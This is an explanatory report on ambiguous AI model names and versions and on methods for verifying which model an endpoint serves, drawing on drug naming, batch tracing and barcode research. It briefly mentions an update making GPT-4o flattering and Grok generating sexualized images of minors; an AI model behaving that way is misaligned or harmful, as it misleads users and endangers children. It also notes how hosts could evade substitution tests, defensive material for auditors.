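Even an exact identifier doesn't always establish which model researchers used. If they went through an unofficial reseller, it may have supplied a different model under that identifier. Dong and colleagues found that no major conference or journal checklist in their field includes a question about how authors accessed the model.

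Many papers also leave out the method. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined software engineering studies that used commercial models. Of 85 articles, eight didn't name a particular model, 50 reported the prompts, and 29 the temperature. Only five studies were suitable for a reproduction attempt. Two of those gave partly similar results, and the other three could not be reproduced. When a paper leaves out both the version and the method, a different result is hard to explain.

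Testing can't always recover the missing information, because providers retire old models. Dong and colleagues found that 34% of papers using closed models from the three large companies relied on at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in biomedical research. It covers 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of these mentions, the model had been retired before the paper was published or was due to be retired within two years of publication. Of 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

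These figures concern retirement, so they don't show how often authors omitted the version. Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, and the full papers may give more detail. They also excluded names too vague to match to a model, such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude", which removed some of the worst reporting from the sample. Their own paper gives the exact GPT-4o snapshot they used to extract the names.

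Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for AI incident reports. It would be useful to know how many name a product, how many name a version, and how many give the date and the host.

### Batch numbers in reports about medicines

Wolfrath and colleagues compare an exact model version to a drug's lot (batch) number. Lot numbers are especially important for biological medicines, which manufacturers make from living sources through complex processes. Batches can differ slightly, and manufacturers change the process over the years. If one batch causes an unusual reaction, investigators need the lot number to trace the reaction to that batch.

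Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues (2019), in *Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports*, examined 49,003 European reports from January 2011 to June 2016. The reports identified the product for 96.7% of the biological medicines suspected of causing a reaction, but gave the batch for only 20.5%, about the same as the 21.1% in 2004 to 2010. In the American database for those earlier years it was 24%, and for conventional drugs it was 7.4%.

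The low average is not inevitable, because availability varied widely between products. The batch was available for 69.3% of reports about human immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood), but for only 1.8% of those about the fertility drug follitropin alfa.

Batch numbers can show that separate reports involve the same batch. In 2014, Israel's Ministry of Health received 11 reports in ten days of itchy rashes after infusions from one batch of immunoglobulin. An investigation found no fault in the batch, but the ministry stopped its sale anyway, and no more reports arrived. At the European rates, about eight of 11 reports on immunoglobulin would give the batch number. For follitropin alfa, most likely none would, and the cluster would look like 11 unrelated complaints about a product with a known side effect.

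A research paper that names "GPT-4o" without a snapshot is like a drug report that names the product without the batch. Vermeer and colleagues list several reasons why batch numbers are missing. Pharmacies and clinics may not record them, the person reporting may not have access to them, and many people don't know they should report them. These reasons probably all apply to AI models too. A chatbot product may also not show users a version at all, whereas a patient who keeps the box can usually read the batch number on it.

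### The Grok investigations

Missing version information can also complicate a regulator's work. After the reports about Grok's sexualized images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. In the United States, state attorneys general from both parties demanded that xAI correct the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that uncertainty about which versions were involved effectively broke the audit trail.

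That conclusion probably goes too far. Their paper gives good reason to think the public doesn't know the versions, but regulators can demand internal records, and xAI may have told them. The paper also doesn't establish what kind of change xAI made. "Grok" is the name of a product, and its text and images may come from different models with separate filters.

The version also matters more for some of the regulators' questions than for others.

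| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Did Grok produce illegal images? | The images, with proof of when and how Grok made them |
| Can people still get such images from it? | Tests of the current service |
| Did xAI's remedy work? | The same requests sent to the service before and after the change |
| Could the problem return? | Details of what xAI changed |

xAI could therefore be responsible for the images even if nobody ever identifies the version. But if investigators test Grok today and it refuses, they can't tell from the refusal whether the remedy worked, whether a later update solved the problem, or whether their requests differed from the original ones. They also need to know whether xAI retrained the model or only added a filter. If it added a filter, the weights can probably still produce the images, and the problem could return in any product that uses the same weights without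 it.

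## Designing and reviewing names to prevent errors

Better names might stop someone from choosing or citing the wrong model, though they can't help a regulator determine which version of Grok made an image. Drug safety specialists have tried changing how names look in print, screening new names before a drug goes on sale, and renaming drugs after repeated mix-ups. Researchers have tested changes to how names look most thoroughly, and the results conflict.

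### Capital letters in the laboratory

Tall man lettering capitalizes the letters that differ between similar names, so the cancer drugs vinblastine and vincristine become vinBLAStine and vinCRIStine. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic literature review of LASA error interventions*, searched for controlled studies of any remedy for look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) errors. Only six studies met their criteria, and all were laboratory tests of this lettering.

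In the largest study, 127 British health workers saw a drug name and then five names, which included either the same name or its look-alike. They mistook the look-alike for the original 4.34% of the time with ordinary lettering and 3.07% with tall man lettering, or about one fewer error in every 80 trials. They were no worse at recognizing the original with tall man lettering. *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) reports that they missed it 4.3% of the time with tall man lettering and 4.5% without.

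Results for lay people were more mixed. When 56 of them judged whether pairs of names were the same or different, the capitals cut errors on different names from 17.2% to 11.1% but raised errors on identical names from 19.6% to 22.3%. The capitals evidently made people more inclined to answer "different". Under the usual statistical model of such judgments, this shift explains slightly more than two of the six percentage points of improvement on different names, and the rest came from people telling the names apart better.

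Results also varied with the task.

| Participants | Task | Errors with ordinary lettering | Errors with tall man lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 health workers | Look for a name among five | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 40 pharmacy students | Judge whether two names are the same | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| 15 nurses | Judge whether two names are the same | 7.3% | 3.8% (with bold type) |
| 15 other nurses | Recognize names from memory | 3.4% | 12.8% (with bold type) |
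| 40 nurses | Find a drug on a mock pharmacy shelf | 2.2% | 2.7% (not significant) |

In the memory test, the nurses' accuracy fell from 96.6% to 87.2%. Perhaps they remembered the emphasized letters and forgot the rest of the name. But the test included only 15 nurses, and the names had both capitals and bold type, so the result doesn't show that capitals alone make names harder to remember.

Capitalizing the differing letters may not be what reduces errors. Larmené-Beld and colleagues reviewed an experiment with 144 health workers in which the error rate was 22% with lowercase names and 16% with either one style of tall man lettering or names entirely in capitals. In another experiment, pharmacy students had an error rate of 3.3% with bold type alone and 4.5% with tall man lettering.

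Bryan and colleagues suggest that tall man lettering has a "quasi-placebo effect", meaning it helps people more if they know its purpose. In one experiment, people responded faster to names with the lettering only after the researchers explained what it was for. This is fairly direct evidence, although it concerns speed rather than errors. "Placebo" is an odd word for the effect, since most warning signs work better on people who know what they mean.

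Comparisons between health workers and lay people are less helpful because the results conflict. One study found that health workers benefited more, while the British study found that lay people did. Health workers may not know what the capitals are for, and lay people usually start with more errors, which gives them more room to improve.

### No measurable effect in children's hospitals

Zhong and colleagues looked for an effect of Tall Man lettering in nine years of records from 42 American children's hospitals, covering about 1.7 million stays. They chose 12 possible mix-ups in advance. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Tall Man lettering and potential prescription errors*, these errors were rare before the lettering was introduced and did not become less frequent afterward.

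In *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?*, Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter praised the study's scale but questioned its methods and called for a definitive study. Larmené-Beld and colleagues point to one serious limitation: nobody knew when each hospital had adopted the lettering, for which names, or whether it had at all. The study could therefore have counted a hospital that never used tall man lettering as evidence that the lettering doesn't work.

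A real benefit could also have been too small to detect. The lettering reduced the British health workers' errors by 29%. Suppose that misreading caused a third of the mix-ups in the children's hospitals and that half of the hospitals used the lettering (both invented figures). Mix-ups would then have fallen by

0.29 × 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 5%

The laboratory and hospital results could therefore both be right. Lambert and colleagues are still correct that no evidence shows the lettering prevents errors in clinical practice. Hospitals that already use it have little reason to stop, because it is cheap, but they shouldn't rely on it.

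Tall man lettering would do little to distinguish many AI model names, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, because they differ only in a digit and digits have no capitals. A menu could show the differing digit in bold, but the bold type would disappear when someone copied the name into a program or a spreadsheet.

In one laboratory study, the lettering helped most when people knew only one of the two drug names. This is encouraging for AI names that differ in their letters, because users often know an older model but not the new one beside it.

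### How FDA reviews a brand name

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug's brand name, but not its generic name, as part of approving the drug for sale. FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) explains how the review works.

FDA staff first compare the name with those of existing drugs, using Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA), the software Karet used to score generic names.

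| Combined score | Category | What FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | Highly similar | Treats the pair as a concern, because different strengths or doses often don't prevent errors |
| 55 to 69 | Moderately similar | Checks whether the two drugs come in similar strengths or doses, then compares details of spelling and sound |
| 54 or less | Low similarity | Generally accepts the name, unless other evidence suggests that people could confuse it |

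The detailed comparison covers features such as first letters, length, dotted letters and the number of syllables. FDA considers two names different in length if one has at least two more letters than the other.

The software finds many more names than reviewers are likely to reject. In one review from about October 2021, FDA staff found 265 existing names similar enough to examine but classed only five as highly similar, counting any that came from an outside study.

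FDA also tests how its own health professionals respond to the name in simulated prescriptions. These tests are small, so if people misread a name once in 1,000 times, a test with 100 readings has a 90% chance of finding no errors. FDA therefore takes any error seriously but doesn't treat a perfect result as proof that the name is safe. Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 could take a sample of about 26,000, which FDA considers unrealistic.

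FDA encourages companies to run larger tests with practicing doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The tests should include handwriting, telephone orders, background noise, different accents and drop-down menus. Companies should also look for reports of past errors, including those from other countries where the name is already in use. The agency then decides case by case, because it believes no single test is adequate.

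An AI company could copy much of this process, but it would have to adapt the software search. When a drug's name is longer than ten letters, FDA leaves additions such as "XR" out of the search. If a company searched only for "Claude", every Claude model would match every other perfectly.

The FDA can also compare a proposed name with confidential names that other companies have submitted. No regulator does this for AI models, but the most confusing pairs usually come from a single developer, which can compare its own planned names. Lack of time for review may be the larger obstacle, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol a week apart.

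### From Brintellix to Trintellix

Dangerous names can pass review. FDA approved the antidepressant Brintellix in September 2013, two years after it approved the blood thinner Brilinta. Brintellix's makers said they had "fully screened" the name before launch, according to Healio's *Antidepressant Brintellix renamed Trintellix to avoid confusion in US* (2016). By June 2015, FDA had received 50 reports of people confusing the two names, according to *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors*.

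FDA warned health workers in July 2015 that the drug names Brintellix and Brilinta were being confused, but it then learned of five more cases, two of them serious. In one, a patient taking Brilinta had a lung biopsy, followed by bleeding and the partial collapse of a lung. Staff had mistaken Brilinta for Brintellix in the patient's records, so they didn't know to take precautions against bleeding. In May 2016, FDA approved renaming Brintellix to Trintellix, without changing the drug itself (FDA, 2016).

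Checking names with a simple similarity score could have missed the risk of confusing Brintellix with Brilinta. Their edit-distance score is only 0.30, below the best cutoff in the 1999 drug study, although their letter-pair score is 0.63. Both names also begin with "Bri", so a doctor who typed those letters could see both. The new name, Trintellix, changes only the first letter of Brintellix, but that is enough to separate it from Brilinta in an alphabetical list.

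In December 2016, FDA changed POCA to give more weight to the beginnings of names, especially the first three letters. FDA explains that electronic prescribing had changed the kinds of errors people reported.

FDA's figures all come from before the renaming, so they can't show whether it worked. Reports had already fallen under the old name, from about 2.4 a month (50 in 21 months) to about 0.6 a month (five in roughly the next nine months). The warning may have made people more careful, or they may have stopped reporting a problem FDA already knew about. A fair test would compare mix-ups per prescription before and after the change and account for the effect of the warning.

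Renaming also has drawbacks. The antidepressant Brintellix has different names in Europe and the United States because the reason for renaming it didn't apply in Europe, where regulators had approved Brilinta's active ingredient under the name Brilique.

Choosing a clear name before release is much easier than renaming a model later. If an AI company renamed a model, published tests would still use the old name, and customers' programs could stop working unless the company kept the old identifier as an alias.

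### Four-letter suffixes for biological medicines

Different companies can make very similar versions of a biological medicine. To tell them apart, the FDA has had a policy since 2017 of adding a hyphen and four meaningless letters to the generic names of newly licensed products. For example, two versions of the arthritis drug infliximab are named infliximab-dyyb and infliximab-abda.

In 2019, the FDA said it no longer planned to add suffixes to older products. The original infliximab therefore has no suffix, and its competitors' names begin with its full name. A doctor who writes "infliximab" could mean the original or any of its competitors, just as "GPT-4o" could be careless shorthand for "GPT-4o mini".

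The suffixes still appear to be in use, since FDA's *Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis (POCA) Program* lists them among the data it updates monthly. They may not help much in tracing side effects. Europe doesn't use them, yet the European reports that Vermeer and colleagues examined nearly always identified the product. The reports usually lacked the batch number, which a suffix doesn't supply.

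A similar suffix could distinguish copies of an open model at different hosts. If one host served the original weights and another a quantized copy, each would have its own suffix. But this would help only if people included the suffix when reporting a problem, and meaningless letters are easy to leave out.

### FDA's advice applied to AI names

FDA calls an addition to a drug name, such as "XR" for extended release, a modifier. XR means the same thing on drugs from many companies. FDA recommends modifiers with an established meaning and asks companies to consider what would happen if someone misunderstood or omitted the modifier.

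"Mini" is fairly easy to understand, since OpenAI has used it consistently for smaller, cheaper models. But if a writer leaves it out, "GPT-4o mini" becomes "GPT-4o", the name of a more capable model, and readers could blame that model for the smaller one's mistakes.

"Pro" is less clear. Google has used it for particular models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI has used it both for versions that apply more computing power to an answer and for an expensive ChatGPT subscription. Someone who reports a result from "ChatGPT Pro" may therefore be naming their subscription rather than the model they used.

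"Thinking" is probably the most confusing of the three because a reader can't tell from the word whether two results came from the same weights. Kimi K2 Thinking is a separate model with its own weights, while Claude's "extended thinking" has been a setting. The "Thinking" option in the Gemini app has already caused this kind of confusion.

FDA describes an experiment in which a company tells participants a proposed drug name and asks what they expect of the drug. The company asks the same questions about a neutral name and a clearly misleading one, to measure how much the proposed name affects people's expectations. An AI company could similarly ask users whether they think "Thinking" is a different model or a setting, and choose another word if many guess wrong.

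The FDA advises companies not to put an established brand name on a drug with none of the same active ingredients, because people may assume it has the same uses. If weights are the active ingredient of an AI model, almost every new Claude or GPT model would go against this advice, and applying it strictly would mean giving up family names.

The rule is more useful where a shared name could lead people to apply one model's test results to another. Ollama's label deepseek-r1:7b, which refers to a retrained Qwen model, is a clear example.

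The FDA also discourages companies from reusing the name of a discontinued drug, because doctors may keep associating it with the old product. OpenAI used the name Codex for a programming model in 2021, withdrew that model in 2023, and reused the name for a coding agent in 2025. Someone looking for safety tests of Codex could easily find results for the wrong system.

An undated alias such as deepseek-chat gives the same name to successive models. FDA's advice would rule this out, but many customers want a name that always leads to the newest version. The name should at least show that the model behind it can change, as chat-latest does. If every provider ended its aliases with "latest" and never used the word for a snapshot, customers wouldn't need to look up whether claude-sonnet-4-5 and claude-sonnet-4-6 are aliases or snapshots.

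The FDA sometimes accepts two brand names for one ingredient, for example when the products have very different doses or uses. It warns that a patient might overdose by taking both without realizing that they contain the same ingredient. Users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 could similarly count the same opinion twice, because the two models have the same weights and probably overlook many of the same mistakes. For example, a company might ask Mythos to write a program and Fable to check it, believing that the check is independent.

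The FDA discourages drug names that mix letters and numbers and can't be pronounced as a word, such as "IVS458". The same rule would exclude GPT-4o and o4-mini. The FDA's main worry about numbers is that people will read them as a dose or a quantity. With AI models, the danger is instead that people will shorten the name to the number, and "4.1" could mean GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 or Grok 4.1.

FDA makes exceptions when a number represents something important to users, such as the proportions in an insulin mixture. Version numbers deserve a similar exception because they show which model is newer.

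The evidence behind these rules varies, and nobody appears to have tested any of them on AI names.

| Rule | Evidence from drugs | Reason to apply it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid names that begin alike | Error reports and a hospital's count of confusions | People search lists of models in much the same way |
| Use modifiers with a clear meaning | Reports of wrong doses and formulations | Analogy, supported by a few cases such as Gemini's "Thinking" |
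| Don't reuse names | Doctors still write the names of discontinued brands | Analogy |
| Avoid numbers | People have mistaken numbers for strengths and quantities | Weak analogy, because the mistakes are different |
| Avoid two names for one product | Known risk of overdose | Analogy, and only if someone uses both models |

The rule against similar beginnings has the strongest case, but it is also the hardest for AI companies to follow. The FDA advises drug companies not to put their own name in several brand names, because the products would then appear together in alphabetical lists. Model identifiers that begin with "claude-" or "gpt-" are grouped in the same way. A menu could avoid the problem by showing the company's name once, as a heading, and starting each entry with the part that differs.

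### Dates and version numbers

Dates are a simple way to tell snapshots apart, but a date without a year can make a newer model look older. OpenAI released gpt-4-1106-preview in November 2023 and gpt-4-0125-preview in January 2024, so the newer model has the smaller number. Putting the year first, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, solves this.

Full dates can still look alike, and a random four-letter code would catch more typing errors. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible codes, and mistyping one letter can turn a code into only 100 others. If a company had 50 snapshots with random codes, the chance that any of those 100 was in use would be about 1%, so the service would reject nearly all such errors. But a code doesn't show which snapshot is newer, so a company might want to use both a date and a code.

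A date or a code doesn't show how much a model has changed. Software developers often use semantic versioning to show how much their software has changed, and some have proposed it for AI models. Each version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. Developers raise the first when a change could break programs that rely on the old version, the second when they add features without breaking those programs, and the third when they fix bugs.

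AI version numbers look similar but don't follow these rules. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has a new architecture, although its number suggests a small update to V4. Some customers' prompts may have stopped working, while others may have noticed only that the answers improved.

It is hard to decide what counts as a breaking change in a language model. Let a(t, s) be the share of attempts at task t that configuration s completes acceptably, and let δ be the largest drop that a customer would tolerate. A change from s₁ to s₂ breaks that task for the customer if

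a(t, s₁) − a(t, s₂) > δ

Both t and δ depend on the customer. A hospital that uses a model to check doses may tolerate almost no drop, while someone who uses it to draft party invitations may not notice a large one. Similarly, the formatting marks that GPT-4 began adding to its code in June 2023 were a breaking change for only some customers.

A model can improve on average and still break something for most customers. Suppose a company tests its old and new models on 1,000 tasks. The old model passes 900 and the new one 930, because it gains 80 tasks and loses 50. If a customer relies on 20 of these tasks, chosen at random, the chance that the new model fails at least one that used to work is

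1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If an update counted as breaking whenever the model lost the ability to do a single task, nearly every update would need a new major version number, and customers would learn very little from that number.

More practically, the provider could publish a list of behaviors it promises to preserve, with a test and a tolerance for each. For example, it could promise that the model will return data in a certain format at least 99% of the time and that its refusal rate for dangerous requests won't fall by more than two percentage points. The provider would raise the first part of the version number whenever an update broke one of these promises.

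FDA has a similar rule for drugs that come with an injector. If a change to the injector is likely to cause mistakes among people used to the old one, the new product needs a different modifier, regardless of how much engineering went into the change. This is probably a good principle for AI models too, although an injector's maker can watch people use it for its one purpose, while an AI company can't test everything its customers do.

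Published promises would also leave out any behavior that nobody thought to test. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so under semantic versioning it would probably have labeled the April 2025 update to GPT-4o minor.

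## Checking which model is answering

Better names help people ask for the model they want, but customers also need to know whether that model is the one answering. Similarly, a nurse can read the right drug name on an order and still pick up the wrong box, so many hospitals have nurses scan a barcode instead of relying on the name.

### Barcodes at the bedside

Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package. Software compares both with the order and displays a warning if the patient, drug, dose, route or time doesn't match.

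*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) compared units of a teaching hospital before and after it introduced barcodes together with an electronic record of patients' drugs. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses, and the researchers reviewed 3,082 orders that staff had copied.

| Type of error | Without barcodes | With barcodes |
|---|---|---|
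| Giving a drug wrongly, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| The same, if potentially harmful | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Copying an order wrongly | 6.1% | 0% |

Errors in giving drugs fell by 41%, and potentially harmful ones fell by 51%. Staff also gave fewer drugs at the wrong time, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

Drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the study did not assign units to the new system at random, so other improvements at the hospital may have contributed. The copying errors presumably disappeared because the electronic record made copying unnecessary, not because of scanning. The totals also cover many kinds of error, including wrong doses, so the drop in wrong-drug errors alone could have been larger or smaller.

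Barcodes on drugs and patients' wristbands can only prevent errors if staff scan them properly. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 kinds of workaround found at five American hospitals. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs or on their belt rings, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others scanned one package several times when a dose needed several packages, so they could miss a package that held a different drug but looked the same. At four of the hospitals, staff overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded.

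Workarounds were even more common in a study of Dutch hospitals, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018). Observers saw them in 66% of 5,793 administrations, although a later analysis of the same data, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, gives 62.7%. The odds of an error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround. To illustrate with an invented figure, if 10% of administrations without a workaround contained an error, about 25% of those with one would.

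The workarounds may not have caused all of those extra errors, since a nurse in a hurry is more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake. Most of the errors were missed doses, and only 8% involved a drug that nobody had ordered, the kind of error that scanning a package is best suited to catch.

*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* followed five wards in London for 16 months after their hospital introduced barcodes. Staff scanned between 5.6% and 67% of drugs, depending on the ward, and scanning declined on four of the five. On the fifth, a senior nurse ran a campaign to promote scanning, and the rate rose from under 20% to over 55%. When nurses didn't scan a drug, they had to choose a reason from a menu. Over time, the most common choice became "barcode unreadable", the first item on the list.

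In one month, 37% of the system's 586 mismatch warnings led staff to change what they were doing. Some of the others were false alarms. For example, the software could warn of a wrong drug when a nurse used two 2.5 mg tablets for a 5 mg dose.

A program that checks an AI model's identity doesn't get tired or busy, so the decline in scanning may not apply to it. But engineers could easily switch off a check that keeps blocking a working service, especially if most of its warnings are false. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

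### Identifiers, hashes and signatures

The simplest check is to compare the identifier a program requested with the one the provider returns alongside the answer. This catches some honest mistakes, such as an alias that has moved to a new snapshot. But a dishonest provider can return whatever identifier the customer expects. The check is then a little like scanning a drug's label after someone has taken it off the package, another workaround that Koppel and colleagues describe.

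Some testers set the temperature to zero or fix the "seed" that controls a model's random choices, hoping to get the same answer each time. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this only reduces variation within one snapshot. It can't guarantee that the provider is still serving that snapshot.

A content hash is much stronger evidence because anyone who has the file can compute it, and changing a single weight changes the hash. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how programmers use hashes for ordinary software. A lockfile lists the exact version and hash of every component a program needs, so the installer can reject any component whose contents have changed. This is useful because attackers sometimes upload malicious components under names that closely resemble popular ones.

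A hash can show that two files are identical, but not who made them. To show who made a file, its developer can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who downloads open weights from a sharing site could use the signature to detect whether a stranger had altered them.

Customers who use a hosted model never receive the model file. Researchers can cite an exact version of a model by its Replicate hash, but a customer who only sends requests still relies on Replicate to run that version.

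Comparing hashes of a model's weights also can't reliably show whether its behavior has changed. Quantizing a model changes the hash completely, even if the answers hardly change. When someone edited Grok's system prompt in May 2025, a hash of the weights would have stayed the same. A useful hash would therefore have to cover the prompts, filters and serving software as well.

### Attestation by secure hardware

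Attestation is meant to show a customer which software and weights are running on a machine that the customer can't inspect. It relies on chips that can isolate a program from the rest of the computer, including from the computer's owner. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint of this kind, which works as follows:

1. The main processor starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in protected memory. The provider's other software can't read or change that memory.
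2. The graphics chip, which does most of the model's calculations, protects its own memory and sets up a secure channel to the processor.
3. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the core of its operating system and its startup settings. This hash is the "measurement".
4. A small program covered by the measurement checks the disk, which extends the guarantee to the rest of the software.
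5. The software that runs the model checks the hash of the weights.
6. The same software creates a pair of keys. Customers use them to connect directly to the protected machine, so the provider can't intercept a request and send it to a cheaper model.
7. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

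To know the expected value, outsiders must be able to inspect the serving software and calculate the measurement themselves. Cai and colleagues therefore require the software to be open source and its builds to be reproducible, meaning that the same code always produces exactly the same file. Without reproducible builds, an honest provider's measurement might not match the one outsiders calculate.

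The weights can remain secret, but then a customer can only confirm that their hash hasn't changed. If an outside tester recorded the hash during a safety evaluation, and a hospital later found the same hash in an attestation report, the hospital would know it was using the weights the tester had examined. Without the tester's record, it would know only that the weights hadn't changed since its last check.

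Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

A busy provider that charges by the token (a word or part of a word) would care most about the last row, where output fell by just under 3%. This suggests that speed is not the main obstacle, although the slowdown could be different for a large model spread across many chips.

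Attestation requires customers to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The provider still houses the machine and can open it, so the guarantee depends on the chip resisting physical tampering.

Providers may be more reluctant to lose flexibility. Because customers' requests go directly to the protected machine, any safety filter that reads them would have to run inside it. If the measurement covered the filter, each filter update would change the expected value, and outsiders would need the filter's code to check the new value. Many companies would probably refuse to publish that code, since it could help people get around the filter.

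A zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, replace the trusted chip by showing that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. But one such system is far too slow for a chatbot, because it takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no special hardware but does need the provider's help. Many services show users a short summary of the model's reasoning. An auditor secretly assigns each model its own set of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often in these summaries. The auditor can later count those tokens in a summary to check whether it fits the advertised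 model.

The method reliably detected swaps between different model families and sizes. But it tests only the summary, so a provider could use the advertised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

### Comparing samples of answers

If a provider won't help, outsiders can only study what the model writes. To check whether an endpoint serves the advertised model, they need a trusted copy to compare it with, which they rarely have for closed models such as Claude. Checking whether the endpoint has changed since last month requires only earlier answers from it.

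Checking that a host's answers are identical to those from a known copy of the model doesn't work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several hosts and to their own copies of two open models, always choosing the most likely next token to remove deliberate randomness. The hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. Different serving software and the way chips round numbers are probably enough to explain this.

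Benchmark scores are a poor test of which model is answering, because small changes to a model often don't show up in them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. The smaller Llama 3 8B lost more, falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test. Even then, a host that doesn't disclose its temperature setting could blame the setting for the low score.

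Model equality testing, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed, compares many answers at once. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy, then counts how many tokens any two answers to a prompt have in common at the same positions. The test statistic is

average match within the endpoint's answers + average match within the copy's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups

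Suppose two answers from the endpoint match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the copy. If an answer from the endpoint and one from the copy match at only 9 on average, the statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the two systems were the same, it would be close to zero.

The tester uses a permutation test to find out whether 6 could be due to chance. The tester mixes all the answers together, divides them randomly into two new groups and calculates the statistic again, then repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random divisions give 6 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the systems probably differ.

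Cai and colleagues found that the test often missed quantization. For small models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would wrongly flag an honest host. It worked better for larger models, but a host could evade it by using the 8-bit copy for only 20% of requests, which made the test no better than chance.

The test can also flag an honest host. Cai and colleagues note that answers from a reputable host, Together AI, can differ considerably from those of a reference copy of the same model, probably because of the host's serving software. This is a false alarm for a tester checking whether the host is cheating, but it may be useful to a researcher who wants to know whether results from one host will hold at another.

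A rank-based test needs only one answer from the endpoint to each question. The tester collects, say, 99 answers from a trusted copy and ranks all 100 by how likely the copy is to write each one. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many questions, a cluster of the endpoint's answers near one end suggests a different model. Because the tester can use ordinary questions and never has to repeat one, the host will find the test harder to recognize. Researchers are also working on cheaper methods, such as the test for resellers in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026).

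None of these tests can name the model that is answering if it isn't the advertised one, but LLMmap, a behavioral fingerprinting tool, is meant to. It sends a few handwritten questions to the endpoint and uses a classifier to find the most similar model in its collection. Its designers chose questions whose answers change little after small adjustments to a model, so that the tool would still recognize it. LLMmap is therefore likely to miss a small update, and it may pick the wrong name if the real model isn't in its collection. The audit of unofficial resellers relied on such matches, which is one reason to treat its stranger results cautiously.

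### Tracking the probability of one token

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes. Before a model outputs each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the answer. A probability of 90% has a log probability of about −0.1, and a probability of 9% has one of about −2.4.

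A single request can therefore reveal up to 20 precise numbers, even if the answer is one token long. Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities. They repeat the request because the numbers vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed. Servers process requests in batches, so other customers' requests can affect the rounding, and successive requests may reach different chips.

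To compare two periods, they average each token's log probability within each period and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ |a₁ − a₂|

Here n is the number of tokens, and a₁ and a₂ are a token's averages in the first and second periods. Suppose that two tokens average −0.10 and −2.40 in May, and −0.16 and −2.28 in June. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.12, so

S = (0.06 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.09

A permutation test then shows whether ordinary variation could produce a gap of 0.09. A gap of that size could be strong evidence of a change on an endpoint with very steady numbers, but might mean nothing on a noisier one.

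In a laboratory test, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They trained some versions a little further, removed some of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared their method with model equality testing and a quiz of 100 algebra questions.

The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher score to a comparison in which the model changed than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect method would get 1.

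| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

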